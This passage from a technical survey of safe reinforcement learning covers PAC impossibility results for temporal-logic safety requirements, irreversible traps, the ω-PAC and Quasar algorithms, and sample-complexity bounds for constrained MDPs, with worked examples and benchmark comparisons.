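Alur and colleagues then prove that no algorithm gives a PAC guarantee for all safety requirements. They let the algorithm run forever and count the steps at which its current policy is more than ε from optimal. A PAC guarantee has to keep this count below some N that does not depend on the transition probabilities. In their counterexample, the agent can wait in either of two states. One is perfectly safe and the other has a small probability p of failure per step, so there are two possible cases, depending on which state is safe. If N is a million and p is 0.00000005, the first 2N + 1 steps pass without a failure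 with probability about 90%, and until a failure occurs, the algorithm's observations are the same in both cases. Each policy it uses in these steps is more than ε from optimal in at least one case, so in one of the cases at least N + 1 policies are, which breaks the guarantee.

This proof covers a single safety requirement, and a modified version covers "eventually reach". Yang and colleagues prove a stronger result, which applies to each non-finitary formula separately and so gives the exact boundary between formulas that can be learned and those that cannot.

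### The first trial of a fatal action

In both proofs, the learner can sample without consequences. An agent that learns by acting in the real world faces a separate problem, which arises even when no event is rare. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates it with another pair of environments. In the first, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step and leaves the state unchanged, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does. In the second, the effects of a and b are swapped. All transitions are deterministic, so trying either action once would reveal which environment the agent is in, but the agent has only one run and cannot undo a wrong choice.

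Suppose the agent picks a at the first step with probability x. Its regret, the reward it can expect to lose over T steps compared with the best policy, is at least (1 − x)T if b is the trap and at least xT if a is. One of these bounds is at least T/2, and Kosoy concludes that every algorithm has regret proportional to T in at least one of the two environments. According to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Hutter had already pointed out in 2005 that such traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments.

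*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action could lead to high reward forever, which gives the agent a reason to try it, but it could also lead to permanent ruin. An agent that knows one safe action can repeat it and avoid every accident, but then it never discovers whether another action is better, and it still needs some source for its knowledge that the first action is safe. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that in sufficiently difficult environments, an agent guaranteed to eventually become optimal will end up destroyed or incapacitated by its own exploration.

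The first-trial argument and the theorem of Yang and colleagues are independent, so a remedy for one problem may not solve the other. A simulator solves the first-trial problem because a simulated disaster harms nobody, but the learner may still miss a rare transition. A learner that knows a minimum transition probability can work out when it has sampled enough, but in Kosoy's environments every transition has probability 1, and knowing this does not reveal which action is the trap. The learner could identify the trap from a transition graph with the unsafe states marked.

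Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues group the assumptions that get around the first-trial problem into three kinds: the agent can recover from every error, it has prior knowledge, or it can get outside help. Kosoy proves a guarantee that relies on outside help. The agent may hand any decision to an advisor who never enters a trap and who picks a best action with at least some small probability. If L = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans, then the regret is at most of the order of L^(3/4) and the number of decisions handed over grows like L^(1/4), so both become small relative to L as L grows. The proof assumes that the true environment is one of finitely many candidates that the agent can list.

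An agent that can ask for help still needs some assumption of this sort. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent ask a mentor what to do and assume that advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. They still find that in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. Their positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The mentor thus takes the place of the missing model, and someone has to establish that the mentor is reliable.

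### Setting a time limit

A deadline is the simplest way around the theorem itself, as the two doors show. Suppose the learner pushes one door 300,000 times in a simulator and it never opens. With 95% confidence, p is then below 3/300,000, or one in 100,000. If the requirement is to stay out of the stairwell for 1,000 steps, the risk of pushing that door throughout is at most about 1%, even if the stairwell is behind it. In general, a large enough sample will probably reveal any transition likely enough to matter before the deadline. Without a deadline, this reasoning fails, because a risk of one in 100,000 per step is consistent with the same clean record but makes an eventual fall certain.

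To prove that all finitary formulas are learnable, Yang and colleagues combine the environment with an automaton that tracks the formula, give a reward of 1 for satisfying it, and apply a known algorithm for episodes of fixed length. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples is at most of the order of

(S·A·H³/ε² + S²·A·H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ)

where S is the number of states of the environment and automaton together and A is the number of actions. No transition probability appears in this expression. For a fixed S, doubling the deadline multiplies the bound by between 8 and 16. In the worst case the automaton is also enormous, with a number of states doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

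The guarantee is weaker because it covers only the first H steps. This hardly matters for a delivery flight, because the battery limits its length anyway. But for a water tank that has to run for decades at one decision per second, H is in the hundreds of millions, and the bound's factor of H⁴ makes it too large to be useful.

### Discounting

Discounting acts much like a deadline. With γ = 0.99, the steps after the 459th together carry less than 1% of the total weight. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) generalises this idea. If a computer can calculate an objective to any precision, then for every ε it can also calculate a horizon H such that the first H steps determine the objective's value to within ε. A learner can then treat H as a deadline.

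Discounting makes the problem learnable, but it also changes the problem. Suppose a robot can choose between two places. In the first, it crashes with probability 0.001 at every step. Reaching the second carries a one-time crash probability of 0.2, but the robot is safe once it gets there. Over unlimited time, the robot is certain to crash if it chooses the first place and has an 80% chance of never crashing if it chooses the second. If a crash carries a penalty of 1 and γ is 0.99, the expected discounted penalty is about 0.09 for the first place and 0.2 for the second, so an agent that minimises it chooses the place where it is certain to crash.

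A better choice of the discount factor γ does not remove this danger. Alur and colleagues construct a set of states and actions where, for any discount factor and rewards the designer chooses, some transition probabilities make the policy with the highest discounted reward a poor one for "eventually reach". They add that the proof is easy to adapt to safety. For a particular environment, a discount factor close enough to 1 may work, but how close it must be depends on transition probabilities the designer doesn't know.

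### Knowing the graph or p_min

In the two-door problem, a learner given the transition graph can choose the right door without trying either, because the graph shows that a₁ can lead to h and a₂ can lead to q. More generally, whenever some policy can satisfy the requirement with certainty, the graph alone is enough to find one.

If every policy carries some risk, knowing the graph is no longer enough. If each push of the better door leads to h with probability 2p and to q with probability p, and the worse door has these probabilities swapped, the graph is the same in both MDPs, and the learner again doesn't know which door is better. Always pushing the better door leads to h with probability 2/3, and always pushing the worse one leads there with probability 1/3. To tell them apart, the learner still has to see doors open, and it still doesn't know how long that takes. This is why the guarantee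 of Fu and Topcu's 2014 PAC algorithm for LTL, which assumes a known graph, also depends on how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state.

A learner that knows the minimum transition probability, p_min, can work out how many samples it needs before ruling out a transition it has not seen. If p_min is one in a million and a door stays shut through about 3 million pushes, the learner can conclude with 95% confidence that the door cannot open.

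According to the summary of existing theory in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026), PAC learning is impossible for "eventually reach" when the transition probabilities are completely unknown. It becomes possible once the learner knows p_min or a similar parameter, such as a mixing time, which measures how fast the environment settles down. The paper adds that such parameters are usually unknown. Its own algorithm guesses that p_min is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. The guess eventually becomes low enough, but the learner never knows when, so the guarantee holds only in the limit.

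A designer can read p_min off the code of a simulator with programmed slip rates. But when transitions depend on wind, wear or human behaviour, nothing obvious prevents one from being ten times rarer than assumed. Such an error is hard to notice because transitions rarer than p_min seldom appear in the data. A very low p_min makes the error less likely, but the number of samples needed to rule out a transition grows in proportion to 1/p_min.

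### Recurrence time and the ω-PAC algorithm

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) replaces p_min with a more direct measure of what the learner lacks. Omega-regular objectives are requirements on endless runs, and they include everything LTL can express. As in the proof for finitary formulas, an automaton tracks the requirement, and its state becomes part of the MDP's state.

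In a finite MDP, if a policy chooses actions based only on the current state, every run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting every state in it. The set it enters determines whether the run satisfies the requirement. In the two-door problem, this set is either h alone or q alone. The policy's ε-recurrence time T is the smallest number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state of such a set at least twice. The MDP's T is the largest value over all such policies. In the two-door problem with p at one in a million and ε = 0.1, T is about 2.3 million.

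Given T, a learner can use finite runs to estimate how a policy behaves over unlimited time. It runs the policy for T steps, records a success or failure based on where the run has settled, and starts again. With ε = 0.05, about 600 such runs give the probability of success to within 0.1 with 90% confidence. This margin allows for an error of up to ε from runs that have not settled after T steps and another of up to ε from the limited number of runs.

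Finding a good policy takes more work, because there are too many policies to test one by one. The ω-PAC algorithm of Perez and colleagues learns a model instead:

1. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and treats the pair as known after k tries. For known pairs, its model uses the observed frequencies.
2. For every other pair, the model assumes that the action leads straight to success.
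3. The algorithm computes the best policy for this model and runs it in the real environment for T steps from the initial state.
4. It updates the counts and repeats from step 3, until the policy can no longer reach an unknown pair within T steps.

The optimism in step 2 drives the exploration. If the computed policy relies on an action that the agent has seldom tried, running the policy probably leads the agent to try it. If the policy does not rely on any such action, its predicted success rests on good estimates. Perez and colleagues prove that with

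k = S²T² · ln(2SA/δ) / (2ε²)

rounded up, the returned policy is within 6ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. They also bound the number of steps during which the algorithm's current policy is more than 9ε from optimal. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, it is at most of the order of S³·A·T³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm needs neither the graph nor a simulator that can start in any state, only runs from the initial state with resets.

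It does need T, which a designer is no more likely to know than p_min. Perez and colleagues therefore derive an upper bound on T from p_min:

T ≤ 2S · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^S)

In the worst case, a run can visit every state only by making S particular transitions in a row, each with probability p_min, and it has to do this twice. With 10 states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, such a sequence has a probability of one in 10 billion, and the bound on T is about 6 × 10¹¹ steps. Since the sample bound contains T³, the guarantee derived from p_min alone is of no practical use even for this tiny environment.

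The true recurrence time can be far smaller than the formula's bound. In one experiment, an agent on a small grid with a trap had to visit two cells repeatedly. The problem and the automaton together had 12 states, and the smallest transition probability was 0.2. For ε = 0.05, the formula gives a bound of about 20 billion steps, but the actual recurrence time was 19 steps.

Given T = 19, ω-PAC took about 40 minutes. The formula for k requires about 71 million tries for each pair of state and action, or up to 3.4 billion in all. With 90% confidence, the algorithm guarantees a policy within 0.3 of optimal, which is a wide margin for a probability. Every policy it returned was optimal, and Perez and colleagues suspect that k is larger than necessary. In a second test, on a chain of eight states, a much smaller k was usually enough.

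These guarantees do not cover accidents during learning. An algorithm that assumes success wherever it lacks data sends the agent towards the actions with the least data, including any that are fatal. On the grid, an agent that fell into the trap lost only the rest of a 19-step run and then started again.

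## Q-learning for temporal-logic goals: guarantees only in the limit

The ω-PAC algorithm counts transitions, estimates their probabilities and plans with the estimates. Q-learning doesn't need these estimates, but it maximises a sum of rewards, so someone first has to translate a requirement such as "visit A and B again and again, and never enter the stairwell" into rewards.

### From a formula to rewards

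*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) and *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) both start by translating the formula into a Büchi automaton. Like a shield's safety automaton, it follows the run step by step, but some of its states or transitions are marked as accepting. A run satisfies the formula if it passes through accepting states or transitions infinitely often. The patrol between A and B needs only three states: "A is next", "B is next" and "failed". Arriving at A moves the automaton from "A is next" to "B is next", and arriving at B moves it back along the accepting transition. Entering the stairwell moves it to "failed", which has no exit.

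As in ω-PAC, the learner then treats each pair of environment state and automaton state as a single state. A robot in a corridor should turn left if A is next and right if B is next, and the automaton state records which is next. With 1,000 locations and three automaton states, there are 3,000 pairs.

Listing all the pairs with their transition probabilities would require P, but Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that the learner can form the pairs while running. It stores the current automaton state and, after each move, checks whether it is at A, at B or in the stairwell and updates that state. It has to recognise these places on arrival but doesn't need to know in advance which action leads there.

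Some formulas require the automaton to guess. For "eventually stay at the charger forever", it has to guess which arrival at the charger is the last. Both groups use automata that need only one such guess per run, and the guess becomes an extra action for the agent. If the robot leaves the charger after the guess, the run counts as a failure.

Maximising the average of the obvious reward, 1 for every accepting transition, can produce the wrong policy. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps with one that, with probability 0.5, takes one at every step and otherwise never takes one. The second policy has the higher average reward, 0.5 per step against 0.1, but violates the requirement half the time. They also found an error in an earlier translation, based on a different type of automaton. In their counterexample, the agent can satisfy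 the requirement with certainty by stopping in whichever of two good cells it reaches first. The earlier reward favours one of these cells, so the agent leaves the other and risks entering a forbidden cell. With even odds on each move, the resulting policy succeeds only two times in three.

### A threshold that depends on the unknown probabilities

Hahn and colleagues add an artificial target state so that success counts more than the frequency of accepting transitions. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, the run ends in the target with probability 1 − λ and continues normally with probability λ (this report's notation, not theirs). The agent earns a reward only for reaching the target. A policy that keeps taking accepting transitions indefinitely is certain to reach it, while one that takes only a few probably won't.

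Write a for the probability that a policy satisfies the original requirement, and f for the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into a set of states that it never leaves. The probability of reaching the target then lies between

a and a + (1 − λ) · f

The second term is undeserved credit, for accepting transitions in runs that may later fail. The best policy for the artificial target is also the best for the requirement if

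(1 − λ) · f_max < a(best) − a(second best)

Here f_max is the largest value of f that any policy attains from any state, and the right-hand side compares the best policy with the best suboptimal one. Both sides depend on P.

The robot from the discussion of discounting chooses between a place with a crash risk of 0.001 per step and one with a single crash risk of 0.2 on the way there. For the goal "never crash", every step without a crash is accepting. With λ = 0.99, the robot reaches the artificial target with probability 0.91 in the first place, because the run usually ends before a crash, and with probability 0.8 if it chooses the second. Q-learning would therefore choose the first place, where a crash is eventually certain. The ranking is correct only if λ is above 0.996, and if the crash probability per step were one in a million, λ would have to be above 0.999996. A designer who doesn't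 know the crash probability cannot tell whether a given λ is high enough.

The exception is that if some policy satisfies the requirement with certainty, any λ strictly between 0 and 1 works in theory. Hahn and colleagues tested a 41-state example of this case. One chain of states had accepting transitions throughout but ended in failure, while the other had none until it reached permanent success. With 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each, Q-learning assigned the two chains equal values when λ was low, and the resulting policy chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. The estimate for the bad chain fell to its true value of 0 only at λ = 0.9999.

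Raising λ makes the reward rarer. At λ = 0.9999, the agent takes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it receives a reward. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) instead gives a reward at every accepting transition and discounts by λ only at those transitions. The agent gets feedback sooner, and the two schemes are mathematically equivalent, so the threshold does not change.

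Hasanbeig and colleagues use a different reward. Their automaton can have several accepting sets, such as one for A and one for B, and the agent earns a reward only for a set it hasn't yet visited in the current round, so it can't keep earning rewards by visiting A forever and ignoring B. But their proof that Q-learning maximises the probability of success requires a "properly tuned" discount factor, and the right setting again depends on the environment. Shao (2025) makes the same criticism of this whole family of methods in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, saying that they come with proofs of optimality but that it is unclear how to choose the parameters the proofs rely on.

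In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) prove convergence in unknown environments without discounting, but only under two restrictions. The environment must be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out a stairwell with no way out. The requirement must also be one that no initial stretch of behaviour can make impossible to satisfy, which rules out "never enter the stairwell".

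### Quasar

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, remove the parameter altogether. Their algorithm, Quasar, handles requirements of the form "eventually reach the target". It assumes that every run ends sooner or later, either in a target or in some other terminal state. For each state and action, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the highest achievable probability of reaching a target. The estimates are fixed at 1 in targets and at 0 in other terminal states, and everywhere else they start at 0. After each step, the learner updates:

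Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

This is ordinary Q-learning without the reward and the discount factor. The step size α has to shrink at a suitable rate as visits to a state-action pair accumulate, and α = 1/n on the n-th visit works.

The usual convergence proof relies on the discount factor, which shrinks the largest error in every round of value iteration. Chang and Bansal replace it with the expected time to termination. Let T(s) be the longest expected time until the run ends, starting from s, under any policy. Suppose the error in every state is at most c · T(s) for some number c. After one exact round, the error for action a in state s is at most the average error in the next states, so it is at most

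c · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · T(s′) ≤ c · (T(s) − 1)

The inequality holds because the step takes one unit of time. Each round therefore multiplies c by at most 1 − 1/T_max, where T_max is the largest T(s). If T_max is 100, the errors shrink as fast as with a discount factor of 0.99, but the goal is still undiscounted. Quasar uses single samples instead of exact averages, and the noise this adds cancels out in the long run, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

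The designer doesn't need to know T_max, but the speed of convergence depends on it. In the two-door problem, where each push opens the door with probability p, T_max is 1/p. If p is one in a million, even exact rounds would need about 690,000 repetitions to halve the error. Before any door opens, both estimates are 0. The estimates also have to be extremely accurate to show which door is right, because pushing the wrong one once and the right one from then on lowers the chance of success by only p. Chang and Bansal prove that always taking the highest-rated action eventually becomes optimal, but how long this takes depends on the size of gaps like this one.

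### Comparison with a model-based learner

The algorithm that Palasamudram and colleagues published in May 2026 has a similar guarantee but estimates a model, using a guess for p_min that it halves at every stage. In stage k, the guess is 1/2^k, and the algorithm aims for a policy within 1/2^k of optimal with failure probability at most 1/2^k. Once 1/2^k is smaller than both the true p_min and the gap between the best policy and the next best, any stage that succeeds returns an optimal policy. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

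The last failure could come very late. Palasamudram and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gap. For an environment with seven states, two actions and only fifty-fifty transitions, the bound is 2^−70, so the guarantee starts at about stage 70. In their experiments on nine standard benchmarks, the policy settled much earlier, at a median of stage 2. The algorithm also computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of success, but these are reliable only if the guess for p_min is low enough. On one benchmark, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the bounds began to move towards each other only around stage 16.

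Quasar needs less memory than a model-based learner. On the largest benchmark, which has 27,766 states and 45,636 state-action pairs, it stores one estimate and one visit count per pair. A full transition table would have about 1.27 billion entries. But a model-based learner needs to store only the transitions it has seen, so the difference is much smaller when each action has few possible outcomes.

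Chang and Bansal ran both algorithms on the same nine benchmarks, with a limit of 36 hours per run. They also tested a version of Quasar with backward replay, which makes its updates in reverse order after each episode ends, so information about the outcome can reach the start of the episode in a single pass. For six of the benchmarks, the table gives the median number of samples each method needed to bring the error in the estimated success probability below 0.01 and keep it there.

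| Benchmark | True success probability | Quasar with replay | Quasar without replay | Palasamudram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 1 | 5 | 147 | 28 million |
| rabin.3 | 1 | 7 | 3.2 million | 930 million |
| firewire | 1 | 215 | not reached | not reached |
| pacman | 0.551 | 10,000 | 15 million | not reached |
| zeroconf | 0.00002 | 1 | 1 | not reached |
| csma | 0.5 | 10 million | not reached | not reached |

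These differences are very large, but most of the benchmarks are a weak test of decision-making. In six of the nine, the true value is 1. Chang and Bansal explain the fast results there with a theorem about problems in which every reachable terminal state is a target. In these problems, every run ends and can end only in success, so all policies are equally good. On zeroconf, the true value is so close to 0 that Quasar's initial estimate already counts as accurate. Its final error is 0.00002, the same as if the estimate had never changed.

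The evidence from pacman and csma is better. Quasar with replay ended with errors of 0.00001 and 0.0005, compared with 0.062 and 0.041 for the model-based learner. But Chang and Bansal used the midpoint of the model-based learner's bounds as its estimate, and Palasamudram and colleagues had found that the policy becomes optimal long before the bounds converge. The comparison therefore shows that Quasar needs far fewer samples to estimate the probability of success, but it doesn't show how much sooner Quasar finds a good policy.

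The firewire result also shows that a guarantee in the limit doesn't determine how fast an algorithm learns. Quasar has the same guarantee with and without replay. The target is at least 76 steps from the start, and without replay, its estimate for the start state was still 0 after 280 million samples, although every episode had reached the target. With replay, the estimate was exact after 215 samples.

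### Regions where the agent can stay forever

Quasar's proof assumes that the agent cannot put off termination indefinitely. The agent could do so in an end component, which is a set of states, with some actions in each, where those actions never lead out of the set and can take the agent from any state in it to any other. A robot that can stand still has an end component in every state where standing still is safe. T(s) is then infinite, and the proof fails.

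A policy can fail even when every value estimate is correct. Suppose a robot can either wait or walk to the charger, and walking always succeeds. Both actions have a correct value of 1, because the robot can still walk after waiting. A policy that picks any action with the highest value may therefore wait forever and never reach the charger.

The standard remedy is to merge each end component into a single state and keep only the actions that can lead out of it. Chang and Bansal describe environments without end components as a building block for the general case, since this procedure reduces every MDP to one. The procedure doesn't need the transition probabilities, but it needs the transition graph, because a set of actions forms an end component only if none of them can lead outside. A learner without the graph has to infer this from samples. Palasamudram and colleagues do so by treating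 their current guess for p_min as correct. With a guess of 1/16 and a 5% risk of error, 47 tries of each action are enough, but if the true chance of leaving is one in a thousand, the learner will miss it 95% of the time.

Before Quasar started learning, Chang and Bansal merged the end components in Pacman, zeroconf and csma, the three benchmarks with a true value below 1. On these three, Quasar therefore worked without the probabilities but benefited from prior knowledge of the graph. Chang and Bansal call removing this limitation the most pressing next step.

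Safety requirements depend on the graph even more. To turn "never enter the stairwell" into "eventually reach the target", the designer has to define the target as the set of states from which the robot can stay out of the stairwell forever. Finding those states takes the same kind of backward calculation on the graph as building a classical shield. A deadline avoids both problems. If the state includes the number of steps left, every run ends on time, and the target is any state with no steps left and no violation. However, the Q-table grows in proportion to the deadline.

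### Continuous states

Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues, in *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), use a deadline to extend the approach to quantities such as temperature, which take infinitely many values. They divide the state space into small cells and tell the learner only which cell the system is in. The cells define a finite MDP, but nobody computes its transition probabilities, and Q-learning runs on the sequence of cells. For any policy, the probability of success in the finite MDP differs from the true one by at most

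ε = T · d · K · m

where T is the number of steps, d the diameter of a cell, and m the size of the region that the requirement refers to. K is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly the probability distribution over next states can change as the current state changes. In the limit, Q-learning finds a policy within 2ε of the best.

The designer still has to supply one part of the model, K. For a linear system with random noise, upper bounds on the coefficients and a lower bound on the strength of the noise are enough. K is larger when there is less noise, and for a system without noise the error bound gives no information. Lavaei and colleagues also suggest estimating K from recorded data, but then the error bound is only an estimate. The convergence theorem for Q-learning also assumes an exact MDP. On a real system, the sequence of cells is only approximately an MDP, because the next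 cell depends on where the system is within the current one. A simulator that can restart from a fixed point in each cell meets the theorem's assumption.

In one experiment, the controller had to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees for ten steps. With cells 0.01 degrees wide and a million episodes, Q-learning estimated the probability of success at 0.970, close to the 0.975 that Lavaei and colleagues calculated from the known dynamics. The error bound was 0.25 for these cells and 1.23 for cells 0.05 degrees wide. A bound above 1 is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 5,000 cells even with temperature as the only variable, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. On a road-traffic problem, the bound was much tighter, at 0.016 for the smallest cells.

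For a car model with seven state variables, Lavaei and colleagues replaced the table with neural networks, for which no convergence guarantee is available. They also added rewards for partial progress. The car learned to avoid an obstacle in fewer than 5,000 episodes with these rewards, but had no success in 10,000 without them. The rewards leave the best policy unchanged if they are smaller than the gap in success probability between the best policy and the next best, but the designer doesn't know that gap either.

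### When to stop, and accidents on the way

A user eventually has to stop training and deploy a policy, but a guarantee in the limit gives no stopping time. Quasar's rule is to stop after an episode in which no estimate has changed by more than a small amount. In the two-door problem, suppose the first door to open leads to the stairwell. All estimates are still 0 and none has changed, so the rule ends training with a value of 0 for both doors, although one of them always leads to the charger. For most of the benchmark runs, Chang and Bansal used a better rule, stopping when the estimates had stayed within 0.001 of the correct values, which they had calculated beforehand. A user with an unknown environment doesn't have those values, and since "eventually reach" has no PAC guarantee without further knowledge, no stopping rule can certify the policy in every environment.

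The convergence proof also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the fatal ones, so accidents during training are unavoidable. If the robot at the two doors takes a random action 10% of the time, it pushes the wrong door and ends up in the stairwell in 5% of its episodes, however long it trains. Chang and Bansal state that their guarantee covers the policy without the random actions, and that the behaviour during training never becomes optimal. In their benchmark runs, the agent chose all its actions at random.

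Hasanbeig (2020), in *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, treats safety during learning as a separate problem. He notes that many exploration methods either allow visits to unsafe states or assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Visits to unsafe states are unacceptable for most physical machines, which may break before they learn anything useful.

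## Limits on expected cost: how many more samples an unknown model demands

Q-learning for temporal-logic goals has no proven bound on training time or on accidents during training. Researchers have proved both kinds of bound for a softer requirement, a limit on expected cost. In a constrained MDP, taking action a in state s has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, and the expected total cost per episode must stay within a budget b. The cost can represent energy, wear or collisions. Below, each episode lasts H steps, and the reward and cost at each step lie between 0 and 1.

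### A linear program over visit frequencies

With a known transition model P, finding the best policy is a routine calculation. Suppose a delivery robot makes two decisions per trip. It first chooses between the hall, which saves time and earns 0.5, and the yard, which earns nothing. The doorway it then reaches is crowded with probability 0.5 if it took the hall and 0.1 if it took the yard. At a clear doorway, the robot delivers its parcel and earns 1. At a crowded one, it can push through, which earns 1 but has a cost of 1 because it may knock someone over, or turn back, which has no reward or cost. The budget for expected cost per trip is 0.2.

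The unknowns are visit frequencies, meaning the share of trips in which the robot takes each action. The problem is then:

maximise 0.5·hall + push + clear, subject to

1. hall + yard = 1
2. push + back = 0.5·hall + 0.1·yard
3. clear = 0.5·hall + 0.9·yard
4. push ≤ 0.2
5. no frequency is negative

Every line is linear, so standard software can solve the problem. The answer is hall = 1, push = 0.2, back = 0.3 and clear = 0.5, with a total reward of 1.2. Dividing the frequencies gives a policy in which the robot always takes the hall and pushes through a crowded doorway 40% of the time. Without randomness, the robot can earn at most 1.0 within the budget.

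Optimal policies for constrained MDPs often need a little randomness. Zhou, Wei and Ying (2023), in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, build on a result from the late 1980s that, with N constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most N of the H·S combinations of step and state. The robot has one constraint and randomises in one place.

Lines 2 and 3 are the flow constraints. They require the robot to be at each doorway exactly as often as it arrives there, and they are the only lines that contain P. Without them, the solver could set "clear" to 1. If their numbers are wrong, the computed policy can satisfy every line of the program and still exceed the budget. For example, if the hall actually leads to a crowd with probability 0.6, the policy's expected cost is 0.24. Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average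 Reward Objective*, give the version for endless runs, where the same lines balance the flow into each state against the flow out of it. They add that P is unknown in most practical cases.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* that Bellman's principle fails in constrained MDPs, so ordinary value iteration is no substitute. Whether the robot can push without exceeding its expected-cost limit depends on how likely it was to meet a crowd in the first place, and it can't learn that from standing at the doorway.

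Many algorithms therefore give cost a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, maximising reward minus λ times cost is an ordinary unconstrained MDP problem. The algorithm raises λ when the cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under. Deep-learning methods often do the same with neural networks in place of tables, but without the guarantees that follow.

### Samples needed with a simulator

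Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many samples replace a known P when the learner has a simulator. In both of their settings, the final policy's reward must be within ε of the best. In the relaxed setting, its cost may also exceed the budget by ε. In the strict one, it may not exceed the budget at all. Up to logarithmic factors, the numbers of samples are

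- relaxed: S·A / ((1 − γ)³ε²)
- strict: S·A / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

Here ζ is the Slater constant, the margin by which the safest policy stays under the budget. In the relaxed setting, the sample size is of the same order as for an MDP with no constraint. For the strict setting, Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the extra factor, at least on the hardest problems.

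Their algorithm samples every action in every state equally often, estimates P from the results, and then adjusts λ on the estimated model with a slightly tighter budget. It returns a mixture of all the policies it computed along the way. The guarantee covers the mixture, but individual policies in it may exceed the budget. The designer doesn't have to know ζ, because about S·A / ((1 − γ)³ζ²) additional samples are enough to estimate it to within a factor of two.

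The reason for ζ is easiest to see with episodes of H steps. Suppose the data determine every policy's expected cost to within Δ. To be sure of meeting the true budget, the learner has to plan with the smaller budget b − Δ, and this gives up some reward. To see how much, take the best policy for the full budget and, at the start of each episode, replace it with the safest policy with probability Δ/ζ. The safest policy costs b − ζ, so the average cost is now at most

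(1 − Δ/ζ) · b + (Δ/ζ) · (b − ζ) = b − Δ

An episode earns at most H, so the switch loses at most H·Δ/ζ in reward. Keeping this loss within ε requires Δ ≤ εζ/H, whereas Δ = ε is enough in the relaxed setting. The number of samples grows as 1/Δ², so the strict setting needs (H/ζ)² times as many. For H = 10 and ζ = 0.5, that is 400 times as many, ignoring constants.

In the doorway problem, the safest policy always turns back and has zero expected cost, so ζ is 0.2, and with H = 2 the factor is 100. Tightening the budget by 0.01 reduces the reward by only 0.01, while the worst-case argument allows for a loss of 0.1. Problems like this one should therefore need far fewer samples than the bound implies.

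The bound grows without limit as ζ approaches zero. ζ is zero whenever the budget is zero, even if a perfectly safe policy exists, because no policy can have a negative expected cost. The theory therefore doesn't cover the requirement "never crash", and a designer who needs it still needs the transition graph or something equivalent.

### Samples needed without a simulator

An agent that can only run episodes from the start state was long thought to need more data. In February 2026, Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, proved that the order is the same. Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs

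- relaxed: S·A·H³/ε² episodes
- strict: S·A·H⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes

With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.5, this comes to 8 million episodes if small violations are acceptable and 3.2 billion if they are not, ignoring constants. The first figure matches the lower bound for unconstrained learning. The second matches the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues only by analogy, because their bound is for discounted problems and H has to replace 1/(1 − γ).

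These figures concern the policy that the algorithm returns at the end of training. During training, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues underestimates the cost of actions it has seldom tried, so that the agent will try them. It compensates by planning with a reduced budget, but individual training episodes can still exceed the limit. On a real robot, an unknown number of the 3.2 billion episodes would use a policy that breaks the limit.

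### Staying within the budget while learning

To keep every training episode within budget, the agent has to err in the other direction and overestimate costs. The algorithm of Yu and colleagues, called DOPE+, does this while still overestimating rewards. From its transition counts, it builds a set of transition models that contains the true P with high probability. Its estimate of the cost of an action has three parts: the average cost observed so far, an allowance for noise in that average, and an allowance for the error in the estimated P. The last part is large enough that, for every policy and every model in the set,

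true expected cost ≤ estimated expected cost

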